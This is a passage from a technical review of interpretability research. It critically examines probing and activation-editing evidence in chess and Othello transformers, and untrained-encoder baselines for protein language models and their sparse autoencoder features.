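Without the edit, about 41 percent of moves are legal on the board with the piece missing, mainly because the model keeps moving that piece. The edit raises this to about 92 percent in the larger model. The edit could have achieved this by discouraging moves from c2, without making the model treat the square as empty.

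The other column is evidence against that, because it shows that the deletion also changed how the larger model moved its other pieces. After the edit, 14.6 percent of its moves were illegal on the real board, such as a queen move to c2 while the pawn was still there. At most 8.0 percent of the moves can have been illegal on both the real board and the edited one, so at least 6.6 percent were legal only if the piece was gone, compared with at most 0.1 percent before the edit.

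This is strong evidence that the model uses the decoded information, though a control that subtracted a random direction of the same length would make it stronger. The edit is also imprecise, because deleting the c2 pawn made the model's other pawns less distinct in the probes' output.

Balogh and Jelasity reached a more sceptical conclusion by playing against their models. One of their opponents chose legal moves that made the probe's decoded board as inaccurate as possible, which should have led a model that relied on that board into errors. Against the standard model trained on 16 million Lichess games, this strategy forced an illegal move in only about 6 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for random legal moves. An opponent that directly sought positions where an illegal reply was likely succeeded in nearly 40 percent. When the first strategy did force an illegal move, the decoded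 board was usually accurate enough to show that the move was illegal.

The choice of layer may help reconcile the two results. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer model, 85.5 percent of moves were legal on the board without the piece after an edit to the fifth layer, but only 42.5 percent after an edit to the last, about the same as with no edit. The model may use the board in its middle layers and still carry a copy to the last layer, where a probe can decode it but it no longer affects the move.

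Karvonen also tested whether the models use their estimate of player strength. Subtracting the average activations for weak players' games from those for strong players' games gives a "skill" direction. Adding this direction raised the larger model's score against Stockfish from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, and subtracting it cut the score to 11.9 percent. The drop is only weak evidence that the model uses the estimate, since many kinds of interference make a model play worse.

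In a better test, on games that began with 20 random moves, adding the direction raised the score from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. The strength probe had classified 99.4 percent of such games as played by weak players, so the model was probably continuing them as a weak player would.

### Othello

Karvonen's study follows work on Othello-GPT. In Othello, each new disc flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between it and another disc of the same colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained one 8-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games and another on championship games. The model trained on random games predicted an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained copy.

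One study trained probes to label each square black, white or empty, and ran the same probes at every layer of a randomized network. Later studies changed the labels or the method. The table compares the best layers of each network.

| Study | Probe and labels | Trained | Random | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | linear; black, white, empty | 79.6% | 73.3% | 24% |
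| Li and colleagues | nonlinear; black, white, empty | 98.3% | 74.6% | 93% |
| Nanda and colleagues | linear; mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | 37.0% | 99% |
| Yuan and Søgaard | alignment between models | – | none | – |

The random network's score of 73 to 75 percent doesn't require any information about disc colour, which is the part of the board that depends on flips. Li and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, because a square fills when a player moves there and never empties again. About 53 percent of squares are empty, so a probe that recognized all of them and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score 53 + 47/2, or 76.5 percent.

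Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe is enough if it labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Their random-network baseline had an accuracy of 34 to 37 percent, which is hard to believe because Li and colleagues got 73 percent from a random network of the same design, and always answering "empty" gets 53 percent. Nanda and colleagues don't explain the low figure, which is close to random guessing among three labels and may mean the probe failed to train properly.

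The choice between these baselines matters little for the trained score of 99.6 percent, which still removes 98 percent of the error left by Li and colleagues' 73.3 percent baseline. It matters far more for the linear probe with black and white labels, which reached 75.0 percent. That probe removes 60 percent of the error left by the paper's own baseline but only 6 percent of the error left by Li and colleagues'.

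Garg got 80 percent accuracy from disc placements without flips, a harder baseline to beat than even the sound random-network one. Knowing only the move number and the square gave 62 percent. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe still removes more than 90 percent of the error left by the 80 percent baseline. Garg's nonlinear probe, with the same labels, reached 89 percent and removed 45 percent of that error. Garg trained each square's probe on about 4,700 positions, fewer than in the original study, which may partly explain the lower share.

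Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar the two became, rather than probing for squares. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. They consider this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes that such models learn the board.

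This is weaker evidence because the study did not compare trained models with untrained ones. Its "non-pretrained" models had not learned language first, but they still trained on Othello. Two untrained networks that receive the same moves could also align well, as an untrained vision transformer did with other networks in an earlier example. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games their preferred move was illegal 27 to 38 percent of the time. Some of the highest similarities still came from the random games, so models evidently don't need to have mastered the rules to match closely.

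Edits like Karvonen's provide evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues edited the activations to change one disc on that board, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of mismatches from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the model can't have been recalling positions from training. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single direction from their linear probe to the activations.

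Being able to decode the board from a model does not guarantee that editing the model's internal board representation will change its moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that first-layer probes did about equally well in Othello models with one, four and eight layers. Editing the representation changed the deeper models' moves as intended, but the one-layer model did not use the board to choose its moves.

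A model that plays legally may not use the board for other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes tests in which researchers fine-tuned pretrained and untrained networks on small new tasks derived from Othello positions, then checked whether their answers to new cases depended on the board. The pretrained models had made legal moves nearly 100 percent of the time, but they did not generalize based on the board.

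## Protein function and structure read from untrained encoders

A *protein language model* receives each protein as a string of letters, with one letter for each amino acid residue. It learns from millions of these strings, usually by predicting residues that researchers have hidden. Unlike with a list of chess moves, a probe can get much of the information it needs directly from the string. For example, proteins in cell membranes are rich in hydrophobic amino acids, so counting amino acids helps to identify them.

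Some labels apply to single residues, such as whether a residue is part of a helix. Others apply to the whole protein, such as its melting temperature. The network, or *encoder*, produces a separate list of activations hⱼ for each of the n residues, so researchers have to combine these lists before they can predict a whole-protein label. They usually take the average, which is called *mean pooling*:

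h = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n

The result is the protein's *embedding*. The usual raw-input alternative is *one-hot encoding*, which gives each position in the chain a block of about 20 numbers, with a 1 for the amino acid there and 0 for the rest.

### Random encoders in 2021

Lu, Lu and Moses (2021) were the first to show clearly that protein researchers needed untrained baselines. In *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression Can Predict Protein Function*, they compared three pretrained encoders with randomly initialized copies.

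| Encoder | Parameters | Embedding size | Training sequences | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtBert | 420 million | 1,024 | 2.1 billion | 23.5 days on 1,024 GPUs |
| CPCProt | 1.7 million | 512 | 32.2 million | 14 days on 2 GPUs |
| Bepler | 31 million | 121 | 21.8 million | 3 days on 1 GPU |

A linear regression predicted a measured property from each embedding. Most of the data came from experiments that mutate one protein in many ways and measure every variant. The proteins included ubiquitin, β-lactamase (an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics) and part of the cancer-related protein BRCA1. On six such datasets and two tasks with green fluorescent protein (GFP), the random encoders did about as well as the pretrained ones. CPCProt was the best of the random encoders and nearly matched its trained counterpart.

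On two harder GFP tasks, one-hot encoding gave higher rank correlations than all the pretrained encoders and was better at picking out the brightest fifth of the variants. In one task, the training variants had mutations at only 120 positions, and the test variants also had mutations at one to four new positions. In the other, the test variants had five to eight mutations that might interact because they lie close together in the folded protein.

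The result for new positions is surprising because a one-hot regression learns nothing about a position that never varies in training, so it has to ignore the new mutations and predict from the variant's other mutations. The pretrained encoders could have supplied general knowledge about the new mutations, but their embeddings still gave worse predictions.

Lu and colleagues also tested a random two-layer network with no structure specific to proteins. The table gives its rank correlations for embeddings of different sizes.

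| Property | 2 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of PETase, a plastic-degrading enzyme | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wavelength absorbed by rhodopsins | −0.23 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Brightness among working GFP variants | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.75, reached with 16 numbers and no pretraining, would have seemed like a success if a language model had produced it. The estimate is rough, however, because the PETase test set had only 52 proteins.

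### Why random encoders work on proteins

Random encoders give each amino acid its own random vector, much as the random BERT did for words. A lot of the information about amino acid identity survives the random layers. With hundreds of dimensions, 20 random vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent, so a linear probe can tell the amino acids apart.

Pooling turns residue identity into composition. If the random layers did nothing at all, the embedding would be

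h = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p₂₀e₂₀

where eₐ is the random vector for amino acid a and pₐ is the share of residues of that kind. A probe can then compute any weighted sum of the 20 shares, such as the proportion of hydrophobic residues.

Random layers can add some information about local patterns in the sequence. A random convolutional filter responds more strongly to some short combinations of residues than to others, and averaging its output over the chain gives a rough count of those combinations. Lu and colleagues suggest this is why random CPCProt, which applies convolutional filters to segments of the sequence, did better than the other random encoders.

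Finally, similar sequences get similar embeddings. Suppose two proteins of 200 residues differ at 10 positions. Before the layers mix information across positions, 190 of the 200 terms in their averages are identical, so the embeddings are close. Proteins that share an ancestor, called *homologs*, tend to have similar sequences and functions. A probe can therefore do well by giving a new protein roughly the same label as its nearest relatives in the training set.

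Lu and colleagues attribute the success of random embeddings to Cover's theorem, an earlier result of the same kind as those on random ReLU layers. None of these results explains why a probe succeeds on new proteins. That success depends on composition and similarity being related to the label.

Composition cannot distinguish two GFP variants that each replace one lysine with a glutamate at different positions, even though one mutation may be harmless while the other destroys the fluorescence. One-hot encoding keeps the variants distinct, but pooling can blur or erase the difference, which is probably why one-hot encoding did so well on GFP.

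### What larger models changed

Later encoders beat these baselines on most tasks. In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) tested transformers from the ESM family and convolutional networks called CARP. They compared each frozen pretrained network with copies that had new random weights, copies with shuffled weights, and one-hot encoding. The table shows results for ESM-1b, which has 650 million parameters, with accuracies in the first two rows and rank correlations in the rest. GB1 is a small protein domain that binds antibodies, and AAV is a virus whose shell protein the researchers mutated. The last column gives the share of the highest baseline's error that pretraining removes.

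| Task | One-hot | Random weights | Shuffled weights | Pretrained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 65% |
| Location in the cell | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 38% |
| Melting temperature | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 38% |
| GB1, random split | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 43% |
| GB1, trained on weak binders | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 26% |
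| GB1, trained on 1 or 2 mutations | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.54 | −2% |
| AAV, trained on 1 or 2 mutations | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 44% |
| AAV, trained on 1 mutation | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 11% |

Pretraining helped most with predicting secondary structure, where the probe classifies each residue as part of a helix, a strand or a coil. Secondary structure prediction was also the only kind of task in which scores kept improving with larger models, deeper layers and longer pretraining. On the other tasks that benefited from pretraining, such as predicting melting temperature, most of the improvement came in the first three to five layers. Pretraining apparently helped on these tasks through fairly simple features that the network learns early.

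The one-hot baseline for secondary structure is too easy to beat, because the probe receives only one residue and secondary structure also depends on neighbouring residues. A random convolutional network combines information from those neighbours, and one of the CARP models scored 0.57 without any training. ESM-1b scored 0.82, which removes 58 percent of the untrained model's error. A probe given the one-hot codes of a window of neighbouring residues might be even harder to beat.

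The AAV results show why one random copy is not enough. Three random copies of ESM-1b had an average correlation of 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.26, when the probe trained on variants with one or two mutations. Shuffled weights were much harder to beat than the random copies on that task but easier on GB1, so neither kind of randomization is always stricter.

The table may understate what pretraining adds, because it uses each network's last layer. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of 13 models on 15 tasks. The last layer gave the best linear probe in only 21 percent of model-task pairs. In most models, scores for whole-protein labels peaked at an earlier layer and then declined, while scores for secondary structure rose almost to the end. Joeres and colleagues think this is because predicting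 secondary structure and filling in hidden residues during pretraining are both tasks about single residues.

Linear probes on current models predict the brightness of GFP variants well. In the ESM-2 family, the correlation rose from 0.75 with 8 million parameters to 0.88 with 650 million. Joeres and colleagues report no one-hot or untrained baseline for this task, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from pretraining. Larger models also tend to have longer embeddings, and longer embeddings improved the scores of random networks in the 2021 study.

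One-hot encoding can still compete with pretrained models when labels are scarce. In *AutoPeptideML*, a study of peptides (short protein chains), pretrained models were generally much better, but one-hot encoding seemed to match them in a few cases. One was predicting whether a peptide crosses the blood-brain barrier, where there were only about 200 training examples and results varied widely between runs.

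### Relatives in the training set

The baseline also depends on how researchers split the data. If they assign proteins to the training and test sets at random, many test proteins will have close relatives in the training set. A random encoder gives relatives similar embeddings, so the probe can copy a relative's label. To prevent this, researchers can group sequences by similarity and keep each group in one set. The random encoder's score should then fall, because the probe can use only composition and short patterns.

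The pretrained network's score will usually fall as well, since its probe also benefits from relatives. The gain grows only if the network has learned something that distant relatives have in common. The best evidence that this happens comes from secondary structure. The test set in the table has minimal homology to the training set, so few close relatives can help the probe, but ESM-1b still beats its random copies by 0.37.

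Classifying proteins by *fold*, the broad shape that distantly related proteins share, should be another good test. Joeres and colleagues did this with proteins from SCOPe40, a collection filtered to remove close relatives. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, rose from 0.71 for the smallest ESM-2 model to 0.85 for the largest. This suggests that pretraining matters, but this study also lacked an untrained encoder for comparison.

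Harder splits don't always favour the pretrained network. The harder GB1 splits divide variants by binding strength or number of mutations rather than by overall similarity. On a random split, the random copies of ESM-1b score 0.79 and the pretrained model 0.88. When the probe trains on variants that bind worse than the natural protein and is tested on those that bind better, the scores drop to 0.35 and 0.52. The difference almost doubles, although it is a smaller share of the remaining error. When the probe trains on variants with one or two mutations and is tested on those with three or four, pretraining adds nothing. That probe had only 381 training variants, which may explain the result.

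Joeres and colleagues found evidence that probes on pretrained encoders also benefit from training on similar sequences. One of their datasets records the stability of computer-designed miniproteins, along with many mutants of 14 of these designs. Probes did better on the mutants than on the designs that had no mutants in the data. Natural-protein databases contained neither group, so pretraining on similar sequences can't explain the difference. It depended on whether the probe had seen enough similar sequences. A high score on mutants of a single protein is therefore weak evidence that pretraining taught the network about that protein's function.

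### A randomized ESM-2 as a control for homology

*Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* introduces DSM, a model that extends ESM-2 to generate proteins as well, and compares it with other protein models on tasks such as predicting an enzyme's class. To control for sequence similarity, the paper uses a random transformer, a copy of ESM-2 with 35 million randomized weights. A second control replaces each embedding with a random vector unrelated to the protein.

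To make tasks comparable, they rescaled each score p as

(p − r)/(q − r)

where q is the best model's score and r is the score with random vectors. The randomized ESM-2 does not enter the formula. A rescaled score of 0 therefore means that the embedding is useless, and everything a probe can get from composition or homology counts in the model's favour.

Li and colleagues' melting-temperature results show how much the choice of r matters. Random vectors would give a correlation of about 0, so r = 0, and the best linear-probe score is q = 0.58. A small pretrained ESM model (43 million parameters) scores 0.48, which rescales to 0.48/0.58, or 0.83. But an untrained copy scores 0.36, which rescales to 0.62. If r is set to the untrained score instead, the pretrained model's rescaled score drops to (0.48 − 0.36)/(0.58 − 0.36), or 0.55. The formula also gives the best model a 1 however poor its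 raw score is, unlike Garg's version, which divides by the distance to the best possible score.

DSM's larger version, with 650 million parameters, had the best average score among models of similar size, and all the pretrained models did much better than random. However, the randomized ESM-2 is a rather easy baseline for it, because it has only 35 million parameters and produces shorter embeddings. The probe that the paper calls linear also has three hidden layers, two of them with 8,192 units, which makes it more flexible than a linear probe.

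A random encoder also can't separate the effects of homology and amino-acid composition, because its embeddings reflect both. A researcher could estimate the effect of composition by training the same probe on only the 20 amino-acid frequencies. The obvious test for homology is to find each protein's closest relative in the training set by sequence alignment and copy its label.

### Enzyme speed from composition alone

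In *Leveraging Protein Language Model Embeddings for Catalytic Turnover Prediction of Adenylate Kinase*, Muir, Grosjean and colleagues (2025) in effect ran the composition test. They predicted how many reactions per second an enzyme can carry out, using measurements for 175 versions of adenylate kinase from different organisms. On average, two versions have the same amino acid at 42 percent of positions.

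The random baseline assigned each amino acid a fixed random vector with 768 dimensions, with all the vectors at right angles to each other, and averaged the vectors over the protein. It involves no network, so it is not a random-network baseline. The average contains only the 20 amino-acid frequencies. A second baseline assigned more similar vectors to amino acids that often replace each other in evolution. The predictor was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

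| Embedding | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector per amino acid | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Vectors based on evolutionary replacements | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Ankh, a pretrained language model | 0.57 | 0.31 |

Ankh beats the random vectors, but it leaves only 16 percent less variance unexplained than they do. Composition alone reaches more than half of Ankh's R². Across five test sets of 35 proteins each, R² had a standard deviation of 0.16 for Ankh and 0.21 for the random vectors, so Ankh's advantage may be smaller or larger than it looks.

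Another simple baseline, the average speed for each type of enzyme "lid", might do even better. The lid is a part of adenylate kinase that must open during each reaction, and enzymes with different lid types differ in speed. Muir and colleagues balanced the types across the test sets to discourage shortcuts, but every type also occurs in training, so a probe that recognizes the lid type can still predict its average speed. Scoring these averages on their own would show how much the embeddings add beyond lid type, much as country averages did for the place names in language models.

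A linear probe on Ankh's average embedding had an R² of −1.4, far worse than predicting the mean speed for every enzyme. With 768 dimensions and only about 140 training proteins, it probably overfitted.

### ProtModernBERT and training from scratch

Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2026), in *ProtModernBERT*, introduced a protein model that matches some older ones with 80 to 90 percent less pretraining computation. They also compared pretrained and randomly initialized versions of several models, but they trained the weights of both versions on each task. The randomly initialized models therefore show what a network can learn from the task's labels alone, and are not random-network baselines.

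The table gives results for the ESM-2 model with 150 million parameters. The score is macro F1, which averages F1 over the classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Disordered residues are those without a stable structure.

| Task | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, then trained | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disordered residues | 0.709 | 0.722 | 4% |
| Secondary structure, 3 classes | 0.703 | 0.842 | 47% |
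| Secondary structure, 8 classes | 0.321 | 0.531 | 31% |
| Location in the cell, 10 classes | 0.400 | 0.661 | 44% |

As with the frozen baselines, pretraining makes a large difference to secondary structure and a small one to disorder, which Martínez and colleagues regard as a more local property. On a disorder test with only 20 proteins, ProtModernBERT scored higher when trained from scratch (0.794) than either of its pretrained versions did (0.744 and 0.753).

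ProtBert is the exception among the models trained from scratch. Its score for location in the cell was 0.050, the same as always guessing the most common location, compared with 0.578 after pretraining. Martínez and colleagues suggest that its older architecture is poorly suited to learning about proteins without pretraining. But the random ProtBert that Lu and colleagues froze in 2021 produced useful embeddings, though for different tasks. The low score may instead be due to the training settings. ProtBert had only four passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00003, which is common for fine-tuning a pretrained model. The researchers used a rate about 27 times as high to pretrain ProtModernBERT from random weights. If ProtBert barely trained, its low score is weak evidence about the architecture, and the gain from pretraining looks larger than it would with better settings.

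## Protein features matched to Swiss-Prot annotations

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) tested whether a single feature of a sparse autoencoder matches an annotation in Swiss-Prot. This is a stricter test than a linear probe on a protein encoder, which can combine hundreds of activations to predict one label. They trained the autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters, six layers and 320 activations per residue. They then repeated the work on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights.

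Their vocabulary has 433 concepts. Some apply to single residues, such as active sites, where an enzyme carries out its reaction. Others cover long stretches, such as a *protein domain*, a part of the chain that folds or functions as a unit and recurs in many proteins. (This biological meaning of "domain" is unrelated to the one in "domain vocabulary".)

The November 2024 preprint of *InterPLM* gives exact counts of the matches. The revised abstract mentions only "thousands" of features and "hundreds" of concepts, but adds that the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 captures substantially more concepts than the small version.

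### Precision by residue, recall by domain

Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders per layer with different settings, each with 10,240 features. They ran 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins through ESM-2 and split them randomly into validation and test halves. For each feature, they rescaled the activations to between 0 and 1 and tried five thresholds for counting a residue as active. A feature matches a concept if its F1 is above 0.5 on both halves.

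Ordinary F1 gives low scores to features that are more specific than the annotation. For example, one feature is active at two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It was active in all 45 of these domains in the test half and nowhere else, so its precision was 1. But the annotation covers the whole domain, so the feature's recall was only 0.011 and its F1 was 0.02.

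Simon and Zou therefore count precision in residues and recall in domains:

precision = active residues inside the annotation / all active residues

recall = domains with at least one active residue / all domains

The recombinase feature now has a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 1.0.

The change is reasonable for testing whether a feature's activity indicates a recombinase, but lenient for testing whether the feature represents the whole domain. A recall of 0.011 from two residues per domain implies an average length of about 180 residues. A feature that was active on a random 2 percent of all residues would touch 97 percent of domains that long. High recall is therefore easy to reach, and a feature with a recall of 1 needs a precision of only one third to match. The recombinase feature has 90 correct activations in the test half, so it could have had 179 more in unrelated proteins and still matched.

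Even so, random activity can't match a rare concept, because its precision equals the share of residues that have the concept. The change makes no difference for single-residue annotations, where the two kinds of recall are the same.

The new recall also allows many features to match the same domain, each by marking a different piece. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026), four features from the paper's own autoencoders share the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain" but are active in mostly non-overlapping parts of it. The number of matching features can therefore be much larger than the number of concepts the network distinguishes.

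### The three-way comparison

Simon and Zou scored the trained network's *neurons* (individual activations), its autoencoder features, and the features of autoencoders trained on the shuffled copy. The table gives the highest counts for any layer.

| What they matched | Units per layer | Matches | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, trained ESM-2 | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Neurons, trained ESM-2 | 320 | 46 | 15 |
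| SAE features, shuffled ESM-2 | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows compare the neurons and features of the same network. Simon and Zou regard the difference between 46 matches for neurons and 2,548 for features as strong evidence of *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. But there are 32 times as many features as neurons, so the difference is much smaller in percentage terms, with matches amounting to 25 percent of the features and 14 percent of the neurons. The 25 percent may be too high, because the methods section describes counting feature-concept pairs, and a feature that matches two concepts would count twice. This would explain why Simon and Zou say elsewhere that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20 percent of features.

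The number of concepts covered, 143 for the autoencoder features and 15 for the neurons, is better evidence. It still favours the features somewhat, because more features than neurons are tested against each concept. The scoring also favours the features. They are rarely active, which helps precision, and the new definition of recall removes most of the penalty for being active on only a few residues. A neuron can also signal a concept with an unusually low value, which thresholds that detect only high values would miss.

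None of this affects the comparison between the trained and shuffled networks, because their autoencoders are the same size and are scored the same way. Subtracting the shuffled network's count from the trained network's leaves all 143 concepts.

### Amino acids survive shuffling

Hundreds of features in a layer of the shuffled network each corresponded closely to a single type of amino acid, such as glycine. The shuffled layers preserve residue identity, as other random protein encoders do, so an autoencoder can find a direction for glycine without relying on what the network learned in training. Simon and Zou note that autoencoders on random language models also find features that reflect the input data.

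No residue type identifies a kinase domain, so a feature can mark a residue as part of one only if the activations at that residue reflect a particular arrangement of its neighbours. Shuffled layers also mix information from the neighbours, but apparently none of the resulting directions matches an annotated domain. Randomization therefore removes the matches to Swiss-Prot sites and domains but leaves the matches to residue types, a distinction that a single list of matched features would not show.

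The autoencoders still found amino acids in the shuffled network, which makes poor training a less likely explanation for the lack of domain features there.

However, the zero depends on the F1 cutoff of 0.5. Disulfide bonds, which hold protein chains together, normally link two cysteines. A perfect cysteine detector would therefore have a recall of 1 for disulfide bonds, and its precision would be the share of cysteines with that annotation. If that share were 20 percent, the detector's F1 would be 0.33 and it would not be counted. A trained feature with an F1 of 0.55 would be counted, although it scored only 0.22 higher. Simon and Zou also plot the best test score for each concept, and subtracting the baseline's score from the trained model's for each concept would be a fairer measure of the gain.

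The zero also applies only to single features. Linear probes on random protein encoders do better than chance on several tasks, so a probe that combines the shuffled ESM-2's activations might decode some of the 143 concepts. The control shows that training made the concepts available as single features, but not that training was needed to decode them linearly.

Simon and Zou also tested whether ESM-2 uses some of its features. In collagen, every third residue is a glycine, and three features are active on glycines in this pattern. Increasing these features at one glycine made ESM-2 more likely to predict another glycine at a hidden position three residues later. Increasing features that detect glycine regardless of the pattern affected only the residue where they were increased. Sensitivity to the repeating pattern is thus a better candidate than glycine detection for something that training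 added, although the experiment covers only a few short sequences.

### Four million pairs

With 10,240 features and 433 concepts, each layer has 4,433,920 pairs. Each pair is scored at five thresholds, giving about 22 million scores, so some pairs could match by accident. If a meaningless pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on each half of the data, about 4,400 pairs would pass on the validation half. If the test half were independent, only about four of those would pass again, far too few to explain 2,548 matches.

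The shuffled network provides a second check. Its autoencoders went through the same search, including selection of the best one by its concept scores, and produced no matches. The search used 6 autoencoders per layer instead of 20. The extra attempts would have to make an enormous difference to explain the result, but it would be easy to equalize them. The autoencoders' settings matter more than their number, because a sparsity penalty that suits the trained activations may work poorly on the shuffled ones.

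The two halves are not fully independent either, because Simon and Zou divided the proteins at random and close relatives can end up in both. A feature that recognizes one family of recombinases would match "tyrosine recombinase" in both halves if most of the examples belonged to that family. This is more likely for concepts with few examples, and some have little more than ten domains in the validation half. Setlur and colleagues reduced the problem by grouping Swiss-Prot sequences at 30 percent identity and taking at most one protein from each group. Applying the same rule to the InterPLM test would show how many of the 143 matches generalize beyond close relatives.

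### Baselines that InterPLM lacks

Simon and Zou did not test a freshly initialized ESM-2. It might scramble the input less than a shuffled copy and yield even more amino-acid features, but it seems unlikely to yield kinase features.

The more serious omission is a baseline that doesn't use a neural network. Biologists already find domains and sites by searching for sequence patterns. A *motif* is a short pattern that allows certain amino acids at each position. A *profile* covers a whole domain and records how common each amino acid is at each position in a family of related sequences. Motifs and profiles would probably match many of the 433 concepts well, and curators use them when they annotate proteins.

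The missing annotations that Simon and Zou found show the value of this baseline most clearly. One feature marks a residue in the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active in a protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot but does contain the motif, according to the InterPro database. The missing label had therefore made the feature's precision too low. But in a public review of the preprint on PREreview, the reviewers point out that simpler tools such as BLAST, which finds similar sequences, could probably supply the same annotation, and they ask whether BLAST fails on this protein.

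If a profile matched all 143 concepts, the matches would show that ESM-2 had learned family patterns that biologists can already extract from aligned sequences, rather than more general principles of protein function. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mainly store such evolutionary statistics. This result would not undermine the claim that training created the features, since the shuffled network lacks them.

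### Coverage in larger networks

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) applied the same scoring to the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, whose representations ESMFold uses to predict protein structure. It used 476 Swiss-Prot concepts and two kinds of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Matryoshka autoencoders must also reconstruct the activations from smaller subsets of their features, which encourages broad features in the smallest subset. The table gives the number of concepts with at least one matching feature.

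| Concepts | Total | 3 billion, TopK | 3 billion, Matryoshka | 8 million, TopK | 8 million, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 195 | 193 | 72 | 50 |
| Regions | 55 | 20 | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| Motifs | 37 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All concepts | 476 | 233 | 233 | 95 | 72 |

The larger network covers 49 percent of the vocabulary, and the smaller one covers 15 to 20 percent. Most of the increase comes from domain concepts, which benefit most from recall by domain. Coverage of motifs and zinc fingers remains low.

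Parsan and colleagues ran no random-weight control on these matches. The baseline from the shuffled 8-million-parameter network was zero, so most of the 233 concepts probably depend on training. But the larger network's baseline could be higher, because it has 2,560 activations per residue instead of 320, and untrained networks can gain from extra width alone. A shuffled copy of the larger network would test this.

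The counts also depend on the autoencoder. The TopK version produced 844 matching pairs and the Matryoshka version 287 from the same small network's activations. Simon and Zou matched 143 of 433 concepts, more than either 8-million-parameter result here, after selecting the best of 20 autoencoders by concept score. A low count may therefore reflect the autoencoder rather than information missing from the network.

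Parsan and colleagues used random features as a control for an intervention. They found a feature that tracks how hydrophobic each residue is and changed it in the representation that ESMFold receives. In the predicted structure of myoglobin, the surface area exposed to water rose by 31.5 percent. Interventions on four randomly chosen features barely changed that area. The effect suggests that ESMFold uses the information, but hydrophobicity follows directly from the residue type. An autoencoder trained on activations from a network with shuffled weights might well find the same feature, so the experiment is not evidence that the feature results from the network's training.

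### Matching features to shapes

Setlur and colleagues asked the reverse question: whether the local shape of a protein predicts where a feature of the small ESM-2 is active. For each residue, they described a window of 21 residues with 44 numbers, mostly measures of how the chain bends, twists and comes into contact with itself. They used structures predicted by AlphaFold. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict the feature's active residues.

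The control shuffled the active and inactive labels within each protein 100 times. After correction for multiple tests, geometry predicted the real labels better than the shuffled ones for 84 percent of features in layer 2, 93 percent in layer 4 and 94 percent in layer 6. These percentages would suggest that almost every feature has a structural meaning.

The predictions are mostly weak. Setlur and colleagues measured them by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Perfect predictions score 1, and random ones score about 0.01 here because features are active on about 1 percent of residues.

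| PR-AUC of significant features | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 95% | 82% | 92% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 3% | 12% | 7% |
| Above 0.6 | 2% | 6% | 2% |

Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that significance doesn't measure predictive strength and focus on features above 0.3. In layer 4, those make up about 17 percent of all features.

The study has no random-weight network, and its shuffled labels cannot replace one. For example, suppose an autoencoder trained on ESM-2 with shuffled weights produced a feature that detects glycine. The 44 numbers include the share of glycine and proline in the window, which is always above zero when the window is centred on a glycine. Glycine is also unusually common where the chain turns sharply. The classifier would almost certainly beat shuffled labels, and the feature would count as geometrically annotated. The high coverage is therefore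 compatible with features that do not depend on training. Features above 0.3 are more convincing because their classifiers rely mainly on the shape of the chain. But amino acids influence shape too, so the same test should be run on an autoencoder trained on the shuffled-weight network.

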